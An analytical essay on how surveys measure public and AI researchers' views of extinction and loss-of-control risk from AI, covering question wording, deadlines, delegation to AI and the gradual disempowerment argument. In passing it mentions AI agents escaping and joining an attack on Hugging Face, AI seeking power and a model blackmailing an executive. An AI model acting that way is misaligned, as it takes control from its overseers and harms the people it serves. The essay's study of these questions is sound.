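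More people choose AI when it appears on a list. In a 2023 YouGov poll that let Britons pick up to three causes from a list, 17% picked AI or robots, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change. The gap between 17% and 9% understates the difference. YouGov's respondents picked about two causes each, while nearly all of Elsey and Moss's filled in three. As a share of everything people chose, climate change was the same in both:

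38 / 200 = 19% from the list, and 58 / 300 ≈ 19% from the blank spaces.

For AI the shares were

17 / 200 = 8.5% from the list, and 9 / 300 = 3% from the blank spaces.

People named climate change about as often without a list as with one, but AI's share was almost two thirds lower without a list. Seeing AI on the list probably prompted people to pick it. The polls were a year apart, but public attention to AI probably didn't collapse in that time.

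Even when a poll provides a list, the results depend on how many items respondents can pick. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April 2023 to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Dupont gives another example of people selecting too few items from lists. When Britons selected all the technologies they thought likely within 30 years, 43% selected a computer program as intelligent as a human, but 72% thought it likely in a separate poll that asked about such a program directly.

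An open question that asks for three answers can miss people who take AI seriously but think three other dangers are likelier. It can also count people who don't take AI seriously. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible might write "AI" because he needs a third answer.

Elsey and Moss found a possible sign that other dangers crowd AI out of people's answers. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party hadn't raised AI risk in its manifesto. They were also much less likely to name climate change, which may have left more room for AI in their answers. Age could have a similar effect, since older people were somewhat less likely to name climate change and so had slightly more room for other answers. In Elsey and Moss's model, each five years of age lowered the log-odds of naming climate change by 0.07. Over 20 years this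 multiplies the odds by e^(−0.28) ≈ 0.76, so if 58% of one group named climate change, about 51% of a group 20 years older would.

AI's rank also depends on the other items on the list. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at two elite Chinese universities to rank possible causes of human extinction, and misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) came last. Yet when the same students ranked the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes, behind surveillance. These rankings could be used to support opposite claims, that Chinese students dismiss the danger or that it preoccupies them. Their answers to a direct question are better evidence of their views, and 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race while 64% disagreed.

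### Mentions of AI since 2022

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, has asked its open question repeatedly. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes its first surveys, of 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Before they read or watched anything about AI, about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI. The samples were small enough that the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

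Later surveys found that the share of Americans naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. It reached 24% in December 2025, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The most recent survey, which the Observatory's researchers ran in 2026 after a summer of incidents with AI agents, found 34%. Elsey and Moss's 9% and the early American figures are therefore out of date.

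The last rise, of 10 points, is larger than the margin of error, which is about 7 points for the difference between two samples of 300. It is less clear whether the rise is speeding up. The share grew by 9 points in the 20 months to December 2025 and by 10 points in roughly the next eight, but with samples this small, chance could explain the difference in pace. The Observatory calls the acceleration speculative and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own.

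The Observatory's panel may also exaggerate the national rise in people naming AI. The Observatory recruits through Prolific and, unlike Rethink Priorities, doesn't report weighting the answers. A reader of its first study pointed out that 74% of Prolific's members had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 and hardly changed among conservatives. If the share of people naming AI followed the same pattern, it would rise more in a panel with too many liberals than in the country as a whole.

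Estimates can vary widely with method, even within one country. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a list compiled by a campaign group, attributes to the Observatory a figure of 19% for the Netherlands and the UK, about twice Elsey and Moss's estimate for Britain. Weighting and the choice of sample probably explain more of the gap than the Observatory's decision to count "computers" as well as "robots", since few people can have written "computers". The Observatory's American results are more useful for tracking change, because it kept the question and the panel the same.

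The Observatory describes people who name AI as "aware" of the risk. Readers objected that someone can be aware of it but think three other dangers are more likely. The Observatory accepted this but doubted that it mattered much, because it thought few people have three other serious worries about extinction. Elsey and Moss's results suggest that it does matter, since nearly all their respondents gave three answers and most of them didn't include AI. Mentions of AI can also rise because other worries recede. As memories of Covid-19 fade, some people who would have written "pandemic" in 2022 may now write "AI" instead, without thinking it any more dangerous than before.

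### Whether people already held the view

The two American surveys from spring 2023 allow the best comparison of the two kinds of question, because both used Prolific and ran within two months of each other. About 12% named AI as a likely cause of extinction, and an estimated 59% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Most people who agreed therefore can't have had AI among the first three dangers they thought of.

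Even so, they may have made up their minds before they read the statement. Few people would name food poisoning if asked for three things that might kill them, but most have long believed that restaurants need hygiene inspections. Rethink Priorities found a similar combination in its June poll, in which an estimated 68% of adults worried at most "only a little bit" about the effects of AI on their daily lives. Since 59% agreed with the statement, at least 27% must have done both, and they could have held both views for years without contradiction.

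But some of the agreement probably did form on the spot. In the British poll 40% neither agreed nor disagreed, which suggests that many people don't give a view when they can easily avoid it. Public First also asked people why they gave a low rating to the danger of advanced AI coming into conflict with humans, and the most common response was that they weren't sure or that it was a gut feeling. Some of the people who agreed with the CAIS statement probably hadn't thought about it any harder.

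A view formed on the spot can still be sincere and reasonable. Many people already believe that governments should guard against anything that might kill everyone, and they apply that belief when they hear that AI might. But the view hasn't been tested against objections. Someone who agrees within ten seconds may change their mind just as quickly when told that safety rules would let China take the lead in AI.

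People can agree that preventing extinction should be a "global priority" without giving it priority themselves. When Public First asked Britons to choose three issues from a list that politicians should do more about, 4% chose regulating new technologies such as AI, compared with 50% for hospital waiting lists. Dupont argues that this test is too demanding, since other abstract causes such as scientific progress scored about as low. That is fair, but politicians also have to choose between issues. AI Impacts, a research group that has collected surveys on the subject, puts the share of people who consider AI the most important political issue below 1%. In The Argument's 2026 poll, 6% of American voters put AI in their top two issues. AI may have become more important to voters since the earlier surveys, but letting people choose two issues would also tend to raise the figure.

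None of these surveys tested how firm the agreement is by putting the statement to the same people twice, a few weeks apart. If 59% agreed each time but a third of them were different people, the total would be stable even though many respondents were guessing. The surveys also didn't give a random half of respondents an opposing statement, for instance that governments should deal with pandemics and nuclear war before spending effort on extinction from AI. Many dissenters made that argument unprompted, so a good many of the people who agreed with the original statement would probably agree with the opposing one too.

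## Extinction, loss of control and willing delegation

The CAIS statement mentions extinction. Some surveys ask instead whether people will lose control of AI, or whether respondents would like AI to make decisions for them. The answers depend heavily on which outcome the question describes.

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers and combined two outcomes in one question, asking for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading venues, about 15% of those contacted.

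A question about extinction or disempowerment covers a future in which everyone survives but nobody has any say, which a question about extinction alone would miss. But the answer doesn't show how likely the respondent thinks each outcome is. A researcher who answers 10% might mean a 10% chance that everyone dies, or almost no chance of that and a 10% chance that people live on under machines they can't overrule.

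### Three wordings for researchers

Grace and colleagues used three versions of the question, and no researcher saw more than one.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Researchers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

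The second row should not be higher than the first. If people can't control advanced AI and it destroys them, then AI advances have destroyed them, so the narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one. Yet its median is twice as high and its mean is 3.2 points higher. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The answers have standard deviations of 23 and 26 points, so the 95% margin on the difference between the means is

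1.96 × √(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 2.3 points.

AI Impacts' 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction, 15.7% versus 20.5%, but with only about 150 researchers in each group, that difference alone could have been chance. The medians make the effect look larger than it is, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers.

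One explanation is that an event can seem more likely when its cause is named, just as a deadly flood caused by an earthquake can sound more probable than a deadly flood. "Inability to control" suggests how the disaster might begin, while with "AI advances" researchers have to imagine this themselves. Another explanation is that some researchers took the loss of control as given and estimated how likely extinction would be after it. A higher answer to that question would be consistent with a lower answer to the one about "AI advances".

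Wording also changes how many researchers appear to be seriously worried. Between 41.2% and 51.4% put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. (Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" at one point, but that can't be right for the upper figure, because the highest median is 10% and so no more than half of any group went above it.) The 51.4% must come from the question about control, because the other two versions have medians of 5%, so fewer than half can have answered 10% or more. The headline "most AI researchers see at least a one in ten chance of catastrophe" is therefore true only for the question about control.

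A fourth question asked researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among the possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. The worst category gave human extinction as an example. Its median was also 5%, but the mean fell further, to 9%, and 38% of researchers gave it 10% or more. Largely the same people answered this question and one of the other three, and an "extremely bad" outcome ought to be at least as likely as extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the lower mean probably comes from the format. Someone who would give catastrophe 30% when asked about it alone has to consider other outcomes when the answers must total 100%.

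### Whether the questions promote the fear

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI poses that risk, and objected that some questions had people assume machines will outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on the risk. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers take the risk seriously and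 that at least one survey should include the question.

The survey's results count against two of these complaints. The question containing the assumption about all-powerful machines produced the lowest mean, but it should have produced the highest figures if that assumption had inflated the answers. Some researchers may have carried the assumption over to the other questions, but they could just as easily have ignored it. Van Erven is right that the questions were vague about how the disaster would happen, but the version with slightly more detail got higher answers, so vagueness may have kept the figures down. A very detailed scenario might have lowered them if researchers had found it silly.

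Researchers also rated their concern about eleven scenarios, not all of them about extinction. 86% thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. Grace and colleagues also ran a small test of emphasis. Everyone saw a definition of AI safety research with examples that included work on existential risk, and a random group saw an additional example about reducing bias. The addition made no detectable difference to how highly researchers wanted to prioritize safety research. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since respondents could easily skim past one extra example.

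The objection is much stronger against treating 5% as a precise measurement. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked (a drop of six would turn 5% into 0.000005%). Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. A box marked "%" may also suggest whole numbers to someone with no figure in mind, and a person who thinks the chance is one in a million has to work out how many zeros to type.

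A reminder about asteroid odds might not have changed AI researchers' estimates much, because they should be better with small numbers than most people, and those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. But wording did affect their answers elsewhere in the survey. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047 and at every *occupation* by 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

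Refusals like Dietterich's could bias the results whatever the wording. If researchers who consider extinction far-fetched are less willing to answer questions about it, the average will be too high. The invitations described the survey vaguely to avoid this. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of such a bias and found no large one, though 85% of the people they contacted didn't answer.

None of this tests Dietterich's main charge, that being asked about extinction makes people take it more seriously afterwards. Testing it would require asking a random half of researchers about extinction and then measuring everyone's concern about AI.

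### Expecting both extinction and control

People can give answers that look contradictory when a survey asks about both extinction and control. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023 whether they agreed with a series of statements. 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and 57.2% agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". If both are shares of the whole sample, they add up to 105.1%, so between about 5% and 48% of respondents agreed with both.

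Somebody could sincerely hold both views, because people might keep full control of AI and use it to design a virus that kills everyone. Respondents may well have misuse in mind, since it was the more common worry in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll. "Will be able to" also refers only to ability, so a respondent might believe that governments could control AI if they tried, but expect them not to try until it is too late. Or she might think that control will work for fifty years and then fail.

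A less flattering explanation is acquiescence, because both statements came in the agree/disagree format and point in opposite directions. Suppose that a share *a* of respondents agree with whatever they read, and that everyone else treats the statements as exact opposites and picks one. The yes-sayers count twice and the others once, so

2*a* + (1 − *a*) = 1.051, which gives *a* ≈ 0.05.

If about one respondent in twenty were a yes-sayer, that would be enough to push the total above 100%. That share is plausible, since it is close to the share of bogus answers Pew found in some online samples. But yes-saying may not be the cause, because a few people who held the woman's view of governments would have the same effect.

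Acquiescence may have added little to the 47.9%. In April 2023, YouGov asked how likely AI was to end humanity, without offering a statement to agree with, and 44% said at least somewhat likely. Anthis and colleagues also asked their own sample YouGov's question about *concern*, and 51.5% were very or somewhat concerned. The three figures are within 8 points of each other, although the 2023 statements had no middle option, so people who leaned only slightly towards agreeing counted as agreeing unless they chose "no opinion".

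A Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025 asked about extinction and control in the same direction: 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would escape human control. At least 10% of respondents must therefore have expected AI to escape without destroying humanity. The real number was probably higher, because some of the 53% may have been thinking of people misusing AI rather than of AI escaping. Most people who expected AI to escape still seem to have expected it to destroy humanity too, though the percentages show only that between 16% and 53% of the sample expected both.

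In the 2023 survey, 57% believed in human control of AI, while in the 2025 survey, 63% expected humans to lose it. These results don't establish a collapse of confidence, because each question named only one outcome, control in 2023 and escape in 2025, and a majority chose the outcome named. Many people might also have agreed in 2023 that "AI will escape human control" if the survey had offered that statement. Some loss of confidence would still be reasonable, since AI systems became far more capable and independent between the surveys.

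### Gradual disempowerment

The word "escape" suggests a struggle that AI wins. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a struggle, by handing over work and decisions a little at a time for ordinary reasons until they can no longer take them back.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. They think voting, strikes and boycotts are part of the reason, but a more important one is that these systems need people to run. A coffee chain depends on farmers, drivers and baristas, who spend their wages on things they want, so businesses do well by making those things. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even dictators some reason to keep their subjects fed, educated and willing to cooperate.

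Now suppose that AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply. People could then lose influence even if no AI lies, rebels or seeks power. Companies that keep human managers lose business to those that don't. Wages, which have made up around 60% of American GDP for more than a century, shrink as a share of the economy, and consumers lose influence over what it produces. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Voters could pass laws to stop this process, but the companies that gain from it would spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

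This could end in what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, where people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, while most decisions and resources pass to AI. That might never kill anyone, and a person living through it could find life very pleasant. It could also end in absolute disempowerment, which could lead to extinction because people can no longer meet basic needs, for instance when AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

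The claim that people couldn't reverse the process is the most doubtful part of the argument. Voters would keep the legal power to reverse it for a long time, and mass unemployment would give them a strong reason to use that power early. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the economy, culture and government would be changing together, so people would be trying to repair one weakened system with another, and anyone who held back would lose out to those who didn't. This is plausible if AI becomes a better choice than people for almost everything. If people remain necessary for even a modest share of important work, they keep some bargaining power and the argument is much weaker.

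A poll question about AI escaping control would not measure support for willingly delegating control to AI. A respondent could say that escape is unlikely and still welcome each step of delegation because it brings faster tax refunds, cheaper medical advice or fewer incompetent officials.

### Polls that offer decisions to AI

A sizeable minority of people accept AI control when a question presents it as a service. The Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank, polled 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, and 41% said they would let an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions. In a global dialogue run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that consults the public about AI, 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions than their representatives.

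If their answers are taken literally, the 41% accepted something close to disempowerment, because voters control public policy through elected politicians, who would no longer control most of it. Fewer people would probably have supported "humanity losing the power to govern itself", though the arrangement could amount to that. Support may depend on whether people imagine being able to end the arrangement. A young voter who thinks Congress could switch the system off after a bad year is agreeing to an experiment, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about a change that nobody can undo.

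In the Collective Intelligence Project's dialogue, 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions than politicians, but this doesn't necessarily show that they want AI to govern. Their agreement may simply reflect a low opinion of politicians, and people can think someone would govern better than current leaders without wanting to give that person power. The participants also weren't a representative sample of any population, so the figure isn't an estimate of global opinion.

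These figures aren't directly comparable with the 63% of Americans who expected AI to escape control. Heartland polled only younger likely voters, and the Collective Intelligence Project's participants came from many countries. People can also be willing to delegate to AI while expecting it to escape control. The polls can't show how the same people would react if they heard about the benefits of delegation and then about what might follow.

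### A British experiment on AI in government

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this on 1,201 people in Britain, recruited through Prolific to match the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three short descriptions of how their country might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each task, they read one of five versions, chosen at random. In one, officials or judges did the work, slowly and with mistakes. In another, AI did it quickly, cheaply and consistently. The other three described the same advantages of AI, but each added a drawback: the government could no longer manage without AI, AI's decisions were very hard to challenge, or nobody knew how AI reached them. Participants had to wait 30 seconds before moving on, to encourage them to read.

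After each description, participants rated two statements, that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and that anonymous forces make the decisions that affect their lives. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean a stronger sense of losing control, the averages were:

| Version | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|
| People do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, benefits only | about 4.5 |
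| Benefits, but government depends on AI | 5.43 |
| Benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| Benefits, but nobody can check the reasoning | 5.43 |

Praise for AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a similar scale, yet people felt less in control. The gain in trust may have had little to do with AI, because the version that praised AI also described a better service, and no version described human officials who were fast and accurate. Better service is a harder explanation for the loss of felt control, because quicker refunds and fairer hearings should, if anything, make people feel more in control. The involvement of AI itself probably caused that loss.

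Adding a drawback had a larger effect. Reading about dependence on AI raised the average score by about 0.9 points compared with reading about the benefits alone, and 81.6% of these readers scored above the middle of the scale. Trust fell below its level in the version with human officials, even though these participants had read all the same praise for AI. Depending on the drawback they read about, 65.6% to 70.5% of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

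The version about dependence describes gradual disempowerment in a single office. The tax authority dismisses its auditors to save money, and people welcome the savings. Then the AI makes errors that the remaining staff can't explain, and by that point too few experts are left to return to the old system. People who read only the first half of this story reacted very differently to the decision to delegate than people who read all of it. A pollster who asks about delegation can therefore get a favourable or a hostile answer, depending on how much of the story the question includes.

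Some of the reaction was to the language, though. The added paragraphs described a tax authority "at the mercy of the AI system" and a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus" that resulted from making decisions hard to challenge. Drier descriptions of the same problems would probably have had a smaller effect. Wuttke and colleagues also asked participants to *imagine* that their country worked this way and then to rate statements beginning "In this country". Someone imagining a country run by unaccountable software could sensibly agree that it was losing control without having changed their mind about Britain. The experiment is good evidence of how people would judge such a government, but weaker evidence that reading about one makes them more worried about their own.

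### Human-like descriptions of AI

Polls and news stories often describe AI as if it were a person that thinks, wants and decides, and many people already see it a little like that. In 2023, when chatbots did little except answer questions, Americans in the survey by Anthis and colleagues rated large language models 44 out of 100 on average for seeking power and 42 for deciding their own goals. If human-like wording strengthens this impression, it could also make losing control seem more likely, since an AI with its own goals might resist being switched off.

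Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, looked for such an effect among American Prolific users with no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix, in one of two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Once people who failed a reading test were excluded, 815 participants remained, 97 of them in the fifth group.

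The researchers measured views on loss of control with statements such as "humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI". They analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, in this case that the wording had an effect and that it had none. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the data are five times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had one. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no effect from inconclusive data.

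When Hou and colleagues combined the articles on recommendation systems and language models, the evidence on loss of control favoured no effect. The articles on recommendation systems alone gave the same result, but those on language models were inconclusive. Language models are the more interesting case, because few people can be afraid of losing control to recommendations like Netflix's. The combined result is therefore weaker evidence about chatbots and AI agents than it seems.

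The group that read the warnings was meant to show that a single session could change people's views at all. Participants in this group did become much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. But the result on loss of control was again inconclusive, even though the articles described AI systems seeking power and a model blackmailing an executive. The experiment may therefore not have been sensitive enough to detect the smaller effect of replacing "think" with "mechanisms".

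The design made a change in this group hard to detect. To avoid repetition, participants responded to different statements about control before and after reading. This doesn't affect comparisons between the two versions of an article, because the statements changed in the same way for both groups. But Hou and colleagues compared the answers of the group that read the warnings only with that group's earlier answers. If the later statements were harder to agree with, they could have hidden a real rise in worry. The questions on safety testing also changed, which might partly explain the apparent fall in confidence in testing.

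Before and after reading, participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Those who had read the warnings used more human-like language afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but its Bayes factor was only 2.7, and elsewhere they describe a factor of 2.9 as weak. If the effect is real, worry about AI may lead people to use human-like language, so a correlation between the two in a survey wouldn't show whether the language caused the worry.

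The edited articles were also neutral explainers, where human-like verbs can mostly be replaced without changing the meaning. A news report on the attack on Hugging Face would be a harder test. When a journalist writes that AI agents "escaped" and "joined" an attack, those verbs describe the behaviour people have to judge when they answer a question about control, and it isn't easy to replace them without losing information.

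## Ten years, fifty years or no date

In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to end humanity, and 44% said at least somewhat likely. The question had no deadline, so people who expected this within a year and people who expected it centuries later could both call it likely. Elsey and Moss (2023) raised this problem in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. In a poll for Rethink Priorities on 14 April, they instead asked about extinction from AI within the next 10 years and within the next 50. An estimated 9% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50.

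### One sample, two deadlines

The 2,444 respondents came from Prolific, and Elsey and Moss adjusted the results to match the adult population, as Rethink Priorities later did in its June poll on the CAIS statement. Up to 91% called extinction within 10 years only slightly likely or not at all likely, and up to 78% said so for 50 years. "Not at all likely" was the most common answer. In June, Rethink Priorities put its share at 66% but didn't say for which deadline. If it was 50 years, the share for 10 years should have been at least as high, because anyone who sees no chance in 50 years should see none in 10. So about two thirds of Americans, or more, answered "not at all likely" for the next 10 years.

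The same people answered both questions, so the 13-point rise can't come from a difference between samples. But respondents who were asked about 10 years and then about 50 will have noticed that only the number changed, and may have felt that their answer should change too. The gap might have been smaller if each half of the sample had seen only one of the questions.

A short deadline may also make people reluctant to say what they think. Elsey and Moss asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who said so themselves. Perhaps some people hid their own view for fear of seeming unhinged by predicting extinction so soon. Elsey and Moss also mention the possibility that people overestimated how worried others were.

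A short deadline can also make age groups look further apart in their views than a long one. In YouGov's poll, 30% of adults under 30 thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, from any cause, compared with 13% of those aged 65 and over. The gap narrowed when YouGov asked about longer periods.

### What a longer deadline should do

A rise between 10 and 50 years is not in itself a framing effect, because the two questions differ in substance. Take a woman who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction in any given decade. She gives humanity a 95% chance of getting through each one, so her chance of extinction over five decades is

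1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

She should answer 5% to the first question and 23% to the second. On a verbal scale, she might move from "slightly likely" to "moderately likely" even though the wording had not swayed her.

It is tempting to set her 23% beside the 22% in the poll and conclude that the public is good at compounding. But her figure is a probability and the poll's is a share of people, so the match is a coincidence. To know how many people should have moved up the scale, we would need to know how they think the danger is spread over time. These three beliefs all imply the same risk over 50 years:

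| Belief about the danger | Risk within 10 years | Risk within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in every decade | 5% | 23% |
| 20% in the first decade, 1% in each later one | 20% | 23% |
| None for 30 years, then 12% per decade | 0% | 23% |

The second row suits someone who expects very capable AI soon and thinks its arrival will be the dangerous moment. That may describe many people, since the median forecast among Americans surveyed in 2023 for *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) was that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person in all areas, was only two years away. The third row suits someone who has used a chatbot and was not impressed. A rise from 9% to 22% would be suspiciously large if most of the public were like the first person and could be suspiciously small if most were like the second, but the poll doesn't show which view is more common.

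YouGov's poll gives better evidence that people react too little to time, because one of its periods was enormous. When it asked about the end of the human race from any cause, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within 10 years and 51% within 1,000. Another 19% were unsure about the 1,000 years, which leaves about 30% who did not think it likely. Yet a risk of just 0.3% per decade adds up to

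1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

over a millennium, and a one in four chance of everyone dying seems enough to count as "somewhat likely". The 30% may have believed that the risk was even lower than that, or that it would fall once people had settled other planets. More probably, many of them had no clear sense of what a small risk does over a hundred decades. Few people would.

### Questions with no date

Taken literally, a question without a deadline covers the whole future. A 5% chance of extinction from AI per decade adds up to more than 99% over 1,000 years, so on that reading it would be surprising that only 44% of YouGov's respondents called it likely. Some people do seem to look that far ahead. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites two earlier studies in which most of those who expected humanity to go extinct thought it was at least 500 years away.

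But other answers in YouGov's poll suggest that most people don't treat "no date" as "ever". With no deadline, 70% said that nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Only 51% of the same people said that humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within 1,000 years from any cause. So at least 19% called extinction by nuclear weapons likely without calling extinction within 1,000 years likely. They can't all have meant that nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity more than 1,000 years from now. Naming a cause seems to have raised their answers more than allowing a thousand years did.

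So the missing deadline probably doesn't explain the whole difference between YouGov's 44% and Elsey and Moss's 22%. YouGov also listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, used a different panel and counted people who answered "somewhat likely", which may be easier to choose than "moderately likely". The rise from 9% to 22% is much better evidence about the effect of deadlines, because those two questions differed only in their deadlines and the order in which people read them.

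The answer format can matter as much as the date. When Rethink Priorities asked in June for a percentage chance by 2100, the median answer was 15%, the mean was 26%, and the most common answer was about 1%. Only 13% answered exactly zero, compared with the 66% who chose "not at all likely" in April. The later date could explain some of this difference, but hardly all of it. Many people apparently use "not at all likely" to mean a small chance rather than none.

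The two polls are easier to reconcile if we convert the June answers to shorter periods. If the risk is the same in every decade, a 15% chance by 2100 is about 2% over 10 years and 10% over 50. A person with that view could reasonably have told Elsey and Moss "not at all likely" for 10 years and "slightly likely" for 50. So a headline that Americans give AI a 15% chance of ending humanity and a headline that most of them dismiss the danger could describe the same opinions.

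Some questions give a vague deadline. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asks how likely it is that AI leads to human extinction "in the next decade or two". The woman who sees a 5% risk per decade could answer 5% or 10%, depending on whether she considers one decade or two. The answer slider starts at zero, which may lower answers further, since anyone who leaves it untouched is recorded as saying extinction is impossible.

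Comparisons between experts often mix periods too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives AI researchers' average estimate of 14.4% within 100 years, then lists undated individual estimates, such as 10–20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of extinction. Yudkowsky's estimate is far above the average whatever period he meant, but Hinton's could imply a higher or lower risk than the researchers' average, depending on how far ahead he was looking.

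### Experiments that vary the date

A split-ballot experiment would show how much the deadline matters, but nobody appears to have published one in which members of the public answer questions about extinction or disempowerment by AI with different dates. The closest is Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, in which adding "within the next 100 years" made no clear difference to the answers. The researchers may have assumed a period of about a century anyway, or expected the danger to come within one. The result is weak evidence of how the public's answers would differ between a 10-year and a 50-year deadline.

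Members of the public have taken part in such an experiment about jobs. In a survey reported in its *Trend across time*, the Centre for the Governance of AI asked Americans whether they agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. The US National Science Foundation had asked a similar question eight times between 1983 and 2003 without giving a time frame. The Centre randomly assigned people to a version of the question that specified 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period. In every group, more people disagreed than agreed, and about a quarter said they didn't know. Agreement seemed to grow slightly with the length of the period, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

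The Centre found this puzzling, because AI should be able to do more human work as time passes. It suggested that people expect a rough decade followed by recovery, as workers and institutions adapt. Since jobs can recover, a longer period can reasonably produce a higher answer, a lower one or no change. Extinction is permanent, so the chance that it has happened can only go up over time. The lack of effect on the jobs question is therefore no reason to think that people would ignore the deadline in a question about survival.

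### Telling people that AI will come sooner

Campaigners can also put a date in the message that people read before they answer. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether a nearer date makes people more worried or more willing to support government action. Their experiment was about losing jobs to AI, not extinction.

They expected an effect because of construal level theory, which holds that people picture events far in the future in general terms and near ones in detail. Distance in space, or between one's own group and others, is supposed to work the same way. The theory suggests that someone who imagines losing their job to AI in 2060 will think about the future of work, while someone who imagines losing it in two years will think about how to pay the rent. The detailed picture should be more worrying and give people a stronger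 reason to want help from the government.

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and the fourth group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, said how worried they were, and rated several policies.

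According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the nearer dates did not make people more concerned about losing jobs than the later one did, or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that read a forecast, taken together, were more concerned about unemployment than the group that read none, but found no difference in the policies they supported. People who read a forecast also expected automation sooner, but not by a meaningful amount.

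2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more believable than a forecast of imminent disruption. They may be right, but chance could also produce this result. With about 610 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is between 5 and 6 points for a yes/no answer near 50%. If 2060 raised worry by 6 points and 2026 by 4, only the first effect would be significant, but we would have no good evidence that the later date raised worry more. With this margin, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of a nearer date.

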